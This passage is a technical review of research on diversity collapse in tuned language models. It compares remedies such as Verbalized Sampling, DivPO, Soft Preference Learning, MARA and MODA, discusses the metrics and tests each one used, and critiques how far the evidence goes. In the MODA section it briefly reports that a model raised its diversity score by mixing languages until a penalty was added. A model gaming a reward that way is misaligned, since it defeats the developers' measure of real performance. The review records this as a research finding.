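The simplest remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the loss of diversity to typicality bias in the ratings, ask for five responses "with their corresponding probabilities" instead of one. In their example, five direct requests for a coffee joke all produced the same joke about a mugging. The new prompt produced five different jokes, including one about cold brew taking a gap year, with stated probabilities from 7 to 18 per cent.

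They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to a prompt. When asked for a joke, it gives the most typical joke. When asked for several jokes with probabilities, it is still collapsed, but the most typical reply is a set that roughly matches the range of jokes the base model learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows the average distance between answers, as a percentage, averaged over several commercial and open models:

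| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Answers with probabilities, after step-by-step thinking | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for probabilities produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. But asking for an ordinary list without them achieved 59 per cent of that gain for stories, 66 per cent for poems and 89 per cent for jokes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from asking for several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating what it has already written, and the probabilities add a smaller amount.

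Average distance also makes any method that produces lists look more diverse than it is. Suppose a model returned the same five unrelated jokes in each of six calls. The average distance between the 30 jokes would be 0.83 out of a possible 1, although only five of them were different. Counting distinct jokes would better measure how much variety the prompt recovers.

#### What the prompt recovers

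The experiment with Tülu 3 70B is the most informative about the cause. With Verbalized Sampling, the diversity of the poems stayed at around 30 per cent after SFT, DPO and RLVR, whereas with a direct prompt it halved at the DPO stage. After DPO, the poems had about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling and 24 per cent with the direct prompt.

If DPO had erased the alternatives, no prompt could have brought them back, so Zhang and colleagues are right to infer that much of the diversity is still in the model, at least for these poems. This doesn't confirm that typicality bias suppressed it, because narrow SFT data could also train a model to give one stock reply to a single request, and asking for a list would help in that case too.

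They also claim that the recovered range resembles the one learned in pretraining. Their best evidence comes from asking a model to name a US state. Direct requests mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states instead, the averages over ten trials closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). But a model that can estimate which states people mention most might still be unable to reproduce the range of stories people write.

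#### What readers saw

Zhang and colleagues did ask people to judge the results, which most other inventors of remedies did not. For each kind of text, 30 people rated how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

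Readers could therefore see the added variety. The paper highlights a 25.7 per cent improvement in human evaluation scores, which matches the rise for poems in this table, so the improvement is in variety rather than quality. Nobody asked the readers whether a poem was fresh or dull. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, and the scores it gave fell somewhat with the basic version of the prompt, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Adding step-by-step thinking largely avoided the drop.

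The printed stories suggest why the distinction matters. With the opening "Without a goodbye", the direct prompt produced three stories in which Elara vanishes. Verbalized Sampling produced one about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out and one about a DJ who collapses at the turntables. The plots have little in common, but a reader tired of descriptions that say what something isn't or lacks would find one in each story. The email contains no apology and no "good luck", the star's end "wasn't a violent explosion", and the music stops with "not a final crashing cymbal, but an abrupt, jarring silence". Three stories are only an illustration, and the opening invites some negation.

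### Describing without sampling

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined the gap that Verbalized Sampling exploits. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, then made 200 separate calls. It answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected which answer it gave, but it could not produce the requested proportions.

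Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets match and 1 when they have nothing in common. Always answering A in the example gives an error of 0.3. Over five targets, the average error was 0.52 with a plain request for one answer, and at least 0.43 with each of seven other ways of asking for one answer. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, the error was 0.03, whether the model gave probabilities or a list of examples.

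The prompt had already stated the target, so describing it may have required little more than copying. A second experiment avoids this problem. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and asked GPT-4o to answer each one as 100 different people, each with a stated age, sex, race, education, income and political party. Compared with real respondents' answers, the error was 0.46, against 0.22 when they asked the model to estimate the public's answers directly. They also repeated some combinations of simulated person and question 50 times, and in 57 per cent of these the answer was the same every time. Each description fits many real people who disagree with one another, though any one of them might also answer consistently.

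#### Locating the damage

Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their tuned versions. In the OLMo 2 family, the error in sampling from a stated distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. DPO raised the error about as much as SFT did. A Mistral model whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF had the same weakness, so the weakness can arise without preference training.

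They then subtracted the base model's weights from the SFT model's and added part of the difference, or slightly more than all of it, to the base model. The error was 0.24 with none of the difference, 0.32 with all of it, and 0.41 with 1.25 times the difference. Everything else, including the prompt, stayed the same. This is unusually direct evidence that the weight update itself causes the narrowing, and it rules out the chat template as the whole explanation in this case.

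Raising the temperature can't undo such a strong preference. For some targets, GPT-4o's favourite token was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

Changing the question worked better. When Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the survey options, the wording and the position of the personal description, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. On five open-ended survey tasks with smaller open models, rewording alone multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average. A tuned model's most likely answer can therefore change with the wording, even when a person would regard the question as the same.

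### Whether prompting is enough

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. Zhang and colleagues, however, present a remedy that needs no training. The two papers tested different things. Karouzos and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning and still asked for one answer at a time. Their experiment shows that this one change at inference failed, not that every such change must fail.

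Verbalized Sampling also doesn't change the response to an ordinary request for a joke, so five people who ask in separate chats can still get the one about the mugging. Both results fit Jang and colleagues' finding that a tuned model may have learned a range of answers but fail to sample from it. They call their own method of asking for a distribution structurally identical to Verbalized Sampling, and the two methods did equally well on their survey questions.

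A chatbot company could use this knowledge without users having to learn a new prompt. Its software could silently request five jokes and show only one, chosen at random. This would make separate chats differ without retraining the model, but it would use more computing, and if every list contained the same five jokes, users would soon see repeats.

Researchers disagree about how much of the base model's range survives training. Karouzos and colleagues think training has collapsed the learned distribution, while Zhang and colleagues think a suitable prompt can approximate the original one. The Tülu poems partly support Zhang and colleagues, but a third of the measured diversity didn't return. Some of that third was probably off-topic text that isn't worth recovering. To estimate how much useful range survives, someone could list the distinct plots in a base model's competent stories and count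 how many of them the finished model ever produces when asked for many at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the Artificial Hivemind study's conclusions and favor prompting as a way to restore diversity. The study originally argued for training-level solutions because min-p sampling had failed, but they think min-p doesn't increase diversity anyway. They also point out that rarer metaphors for time, such as a pickpocket, already appear under the ordinary prompt, so a different prompt can make them more common. In their tests, prompting reliably increased the distance between answers. This is a good argument against giving up on prompts, though metaphors that differ more from each other aren't necessarily better.

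Jang and colleagues nevertheless expect a lasting fix to come from changing the training objective. If training rewards each answer separately, repeating the best one is an optimal strategy, and no prompt changes that. They suggest rewarding groups of answers instead, but they didn't test this. Several other researchers have tried versions of this idea or changed the objective in other ways, mostly in preference or reward training. Losses such as GEM are designed to preserve variety earlier, during SFT.

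### Choosing rarer winners

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept DPO's loss and changed the pairs it learns from. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers with scores close to the highest form a pool of possible winners, and those close to the lowest form a pool of possible losers.
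3. The rarest answer among the possible winners becomes the winner, and the most common among the possible losers becomes the loser.
4. DPO trains on this pair in the usual way.

Suppose the mugging joke scores 1.0 and the gap-year joke 0.9, and the model tells the mugging joke ten times as often as the gap-year joke. Ordinary DPO that pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would choose the mugging joke as the winner. DivPO would choose the gap-year joke because it is rarer, provided that its score was within a margin of the top score set by the developer. DivPO can measure rarity by the answer's probability under the model, by how common its words are, or by asking another language model.

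In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any answer in the right format received the same reward. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, distinct values made up an average of 24 per cent of its valid answers for each attribute. When the model generated new pairs throughout training, ordinary DPO reduced this to 9 per cent and DivPO raised it to 54. Models trained with either method used the right format nearly every time.

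This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, because the loss was the same. A preference-training algorithm doesn't have to narrow a model if rarer answers win the comparisons. DivPO also addresses the problem that a rater sees only one answer at a time, since an answer's chance of winning now depends on what else the model tends to produce. But DivPO doesn't show that human raters caused the original narrowing, because the test used no human preferences and ordinary DPO still narrowed the model.

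#### From keywords to stories

The gains were smaller for prose. Lanchantin and colleagues first asked models for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. The model trained with DivPO produced 75 per cent more distinct words than the one trained with DPO, but its output scored 6 per cent lower on a reward model. They then had the original Llama model, which had not been trained with DivPO, write one-paragraph stories from the keywords. Stories based on the DivPO model's keywords contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's, and only 6 per cent more than those based on the original model's own.

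A word count is a poor measure of banality, as the keywords for "The Eyes of the World" show. In 16 attempts, the DPO model used "witness" 11 times and "global" 10 times. The DivPO model used almost twice as many distinct words, and its most common ones included "omniscient", "ominous", "prophecy" and "enigmatic". Those words are less repetitive, but they could be stock vocabulary from fantasy blurbs. Lanchantin and colleagues used no human readers, so they showed that the output was more varied but not that it was less banal.

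### Separating variety from caution

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for giving variety and closeness to the reference model a single shared weight. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two separately:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$$

Here α rewards entropy and has nothing to do with typicality bias, which earlier formulas also represented by α. The β term rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. If α equals β, this is the usual objective. The best policy is now

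$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

Take the three coffee jokes with reference probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With β fixed at 0.05, the best policy changes with α:

| α | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, the usual objective | 92% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
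| 1 | 38% | 33% | 29% |

The jokes stay in the same order of likelihood, but the gaps between them shrink. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers. Unlike raising the ordinary temperature, this method can make an unlikely but sensible story more common without making every odd word more common.

Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B chat model with the method and compared it with a DPO model at various temperatures. They paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of diversity. In all nine pairings, their method offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature, and in six it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. Quality still fell as α rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense. On maths problems, ordinary DPO was better for easy and medium questions, but their method helped on hard ones when the model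 had many attempts.

These results support controlling variety separately as a practical tool, but they are weaker evidence that the KL penalty caused the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues' method could work even if the penalty did not cause the loss, because the formula flattens the reference model's probabilities along with the effect of the rewards, so it would also help a model that SFT had narrowed.

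They didn't test it on readers either. They used a reward model and GPT-4o-mini to measure quality, and embeddings and GPT-4o-mini to measure diversity. In their two sample stories about a doctor and a relative, the method changed the characters more than the kind of story. Dr Alanna and her mother in one, and Dr Emma Hughes and her sister in the other, replace Dr Amelia and her ailing father. But both are still sentimental scenes of family illness, one with golden sunlight and the other with a trembling heart.

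### Giving good answers equal chances

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the target of reward maximisation and work backwards. If the best policy concentrates on one answer, they reason, a developer should change the rewards until the best policy is the one they want. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves bad answers' rewards alone. It replaces the reward of every answer that scores at least a threshold τ with

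$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The anchor, *z*, is the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model. Other good answers get a slightly higher reward, just enough to offset their lower initial probability.

For the three coffee jokes, let β be 0.05 and τ be 0.8, so that all three count as good. The first joke is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The second gets 1 + 0.05 × log(0.5/0.3), or 1.026, and the third gets 1 + 0.05 × log(0.5/0.2), or 1.046. Putting these into the formula for the best policy gives:

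| Joke | Reference probability | Original reward | Usual best policy | MARA reward | Best policy with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1.0 | 92% | 1.000 | 33% |
| Second | 30% | 0.9 | 7.5% | 1.026 | 33% |
| Third | 20% | 0.8 | 0.7% | 1.046 | 33% |

The method needs no measure of diversity, and changing the rewards takes only a couple of lines of code. But the developer has to ignore differences in score above the threshold, so a joke that only just qualifies becomes as likely as the best one.

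MARA gives every acceptable text the same probability, so an idea that can be worded in more ways will appear more often. If a model can word one joke in 35 acceptable ways and another in seven, the first will make up 83 per cent of the total for the two. This follows from the formula, and it suggests that MARA suits short answers better than stories.

#### Results

When the task was to produce either 1 or 2, all but one run with the ordinary objective had collapsed. With MARA, many runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often and still got the format right. MARA gives slightly more reward to whichever number was rarer at the start, which offsets the other number's advantage. The remedy worked, but the result only partly supports the diagnosis, since the target alone doesn't explain why the ordinary runs collapsed.

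GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a small Qwen3 chat model with creative questions:

| Model | Score from a second reward model | Different answers per prompt | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 |
| MARA with the usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
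| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

GX-Chen and colleagues write on the project's web page that their method improves diversity "with no loss in quality". The table supports this for diversity of wording. The number of different answers also rose, but the margins of error are about 0.25, so even the largest gain over GRPO could be due to chance. Diversity of meaning stayed below its starting level. A reward model judged the answers and no human read them, so at best the results suggest that the trained model found more ways to say similar things that a reward model scores highly.

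### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MODA, which trains one model to behave like a group. Each prompt goes to the model six times, with a system instruction that says only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. Training rewards each role for differing from the others, so the model has to learn what each number should mean.

An answer's diversity score is its distance from the most similar of the other five:

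$$d(y_i)=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(y_i,y_j)}{2}$$

If the answers for five roles all use the mugging joke and the answer for the sixth uses another, only the sixth gets a diversity score. An average distance would have rewarded the other five slightly, because each differs from the sixth. The score counts only if the answer passes a quality threshold, which the software sets for each prompt from a reward model's scores for five answers by the original model. The software also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and leaked role labels. Without the language penalty, the model sometimes raised its diversity score by mixing languages.

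Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 chat model gave 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. On held-out open-ended prompts, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for a version trained with DivPO. The trained model's answers were also 77 per cent further apart than those of an untrained model given the same numbered roles in its prompt, so the roles alone were not enough. Training only for quality made the roles less diverse, and training only for diversity ruined the model's accuracy when it used them. An earlier workshop version of *Forty Shades of Blue* reported a 29 per cent increase in this kind of diversity and the later version reports 265 per cent, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up.

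These tests show that reinforcement learning can increase variety when the reward favors it. DivPO and MODA both make an answer's reward depend on the other answers, and both increase variety. This supports the view that judging answers one at a time is part of the problem, but it doesn't establish how much of the original loss of variety came from that.

#### Variety that may not be useful

The paper reports better quality as well as more diversity, but for the open-ended prompts its "quality" figure is accuracy on general tests, such as maths and multiple-choice questions, which the model takes without a role. The figure therefore shows that training didn't damage the model's ordinary abilities, but it doesn't measure whether the varied answers were good. On another creative benchmark, which did score the answers themselves, quality rose from 4.6 to 5.5 with the model's written reasoning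 switched off, but fell from 4.9 to 3.4 with it switched on.

With reasoning on, the average distance between MODA's open-ended answers reached 0.91, at least as large as the typical distance between answers to unrelated prompts in the Artificial Hivemind study. The two studies may have used different embedding models, so their scales may not be comparable. If they are, some of MODA's answers probably didn't address the question.

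A printed example shows a milder version of the problem. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles named that book, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Four of these titles contain "night", and *The Night Fire* is a much less obvious answer than *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Measured by embeddings, this would be a large gain in diversity, but a reader might prefer the original answer.

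Someone who doesn't use the numbered roles gets the model's standard behaviour, which the paper presents as an advantage for questions with one right answer. But as with Verbalized Sampling, someone has to request the variety. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) separates ways of solving a problem earlier, during SFT, by training a different model for each. After reinforcement learning, this approach matched ordinary SFT on the first attempt and did better from the second attempt onwards. Variety introduced before the reward stage can therefore survive it, at least when a program can check the answers.

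### Habits that cross prompts

All these remedies aim to widen the range of answers to a single prompt, but much of what readers complain about, such as the "not X but Y" construction, recurs across prompts. DivPO and MODA compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. If six stories have different plots but all use the same figure of speech, they will count as varied under an embedding that mainly captures meaning. MARA and Soft Preference Learning could make a plainer version of a sentence more common, but neither detects habits that recur from one subject to the next.

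A developer could extend the comparison by checking each new story against the model's answers to hundreds of other prompts and lowering the reward for phrases that recur. Testing the result would be harder, because one reader would need to see many texts by the same model on different subjects, from before and after the change, and say which set was more tiresome. The only readers in these studies saw two outputs at a time and judged how much they differed.
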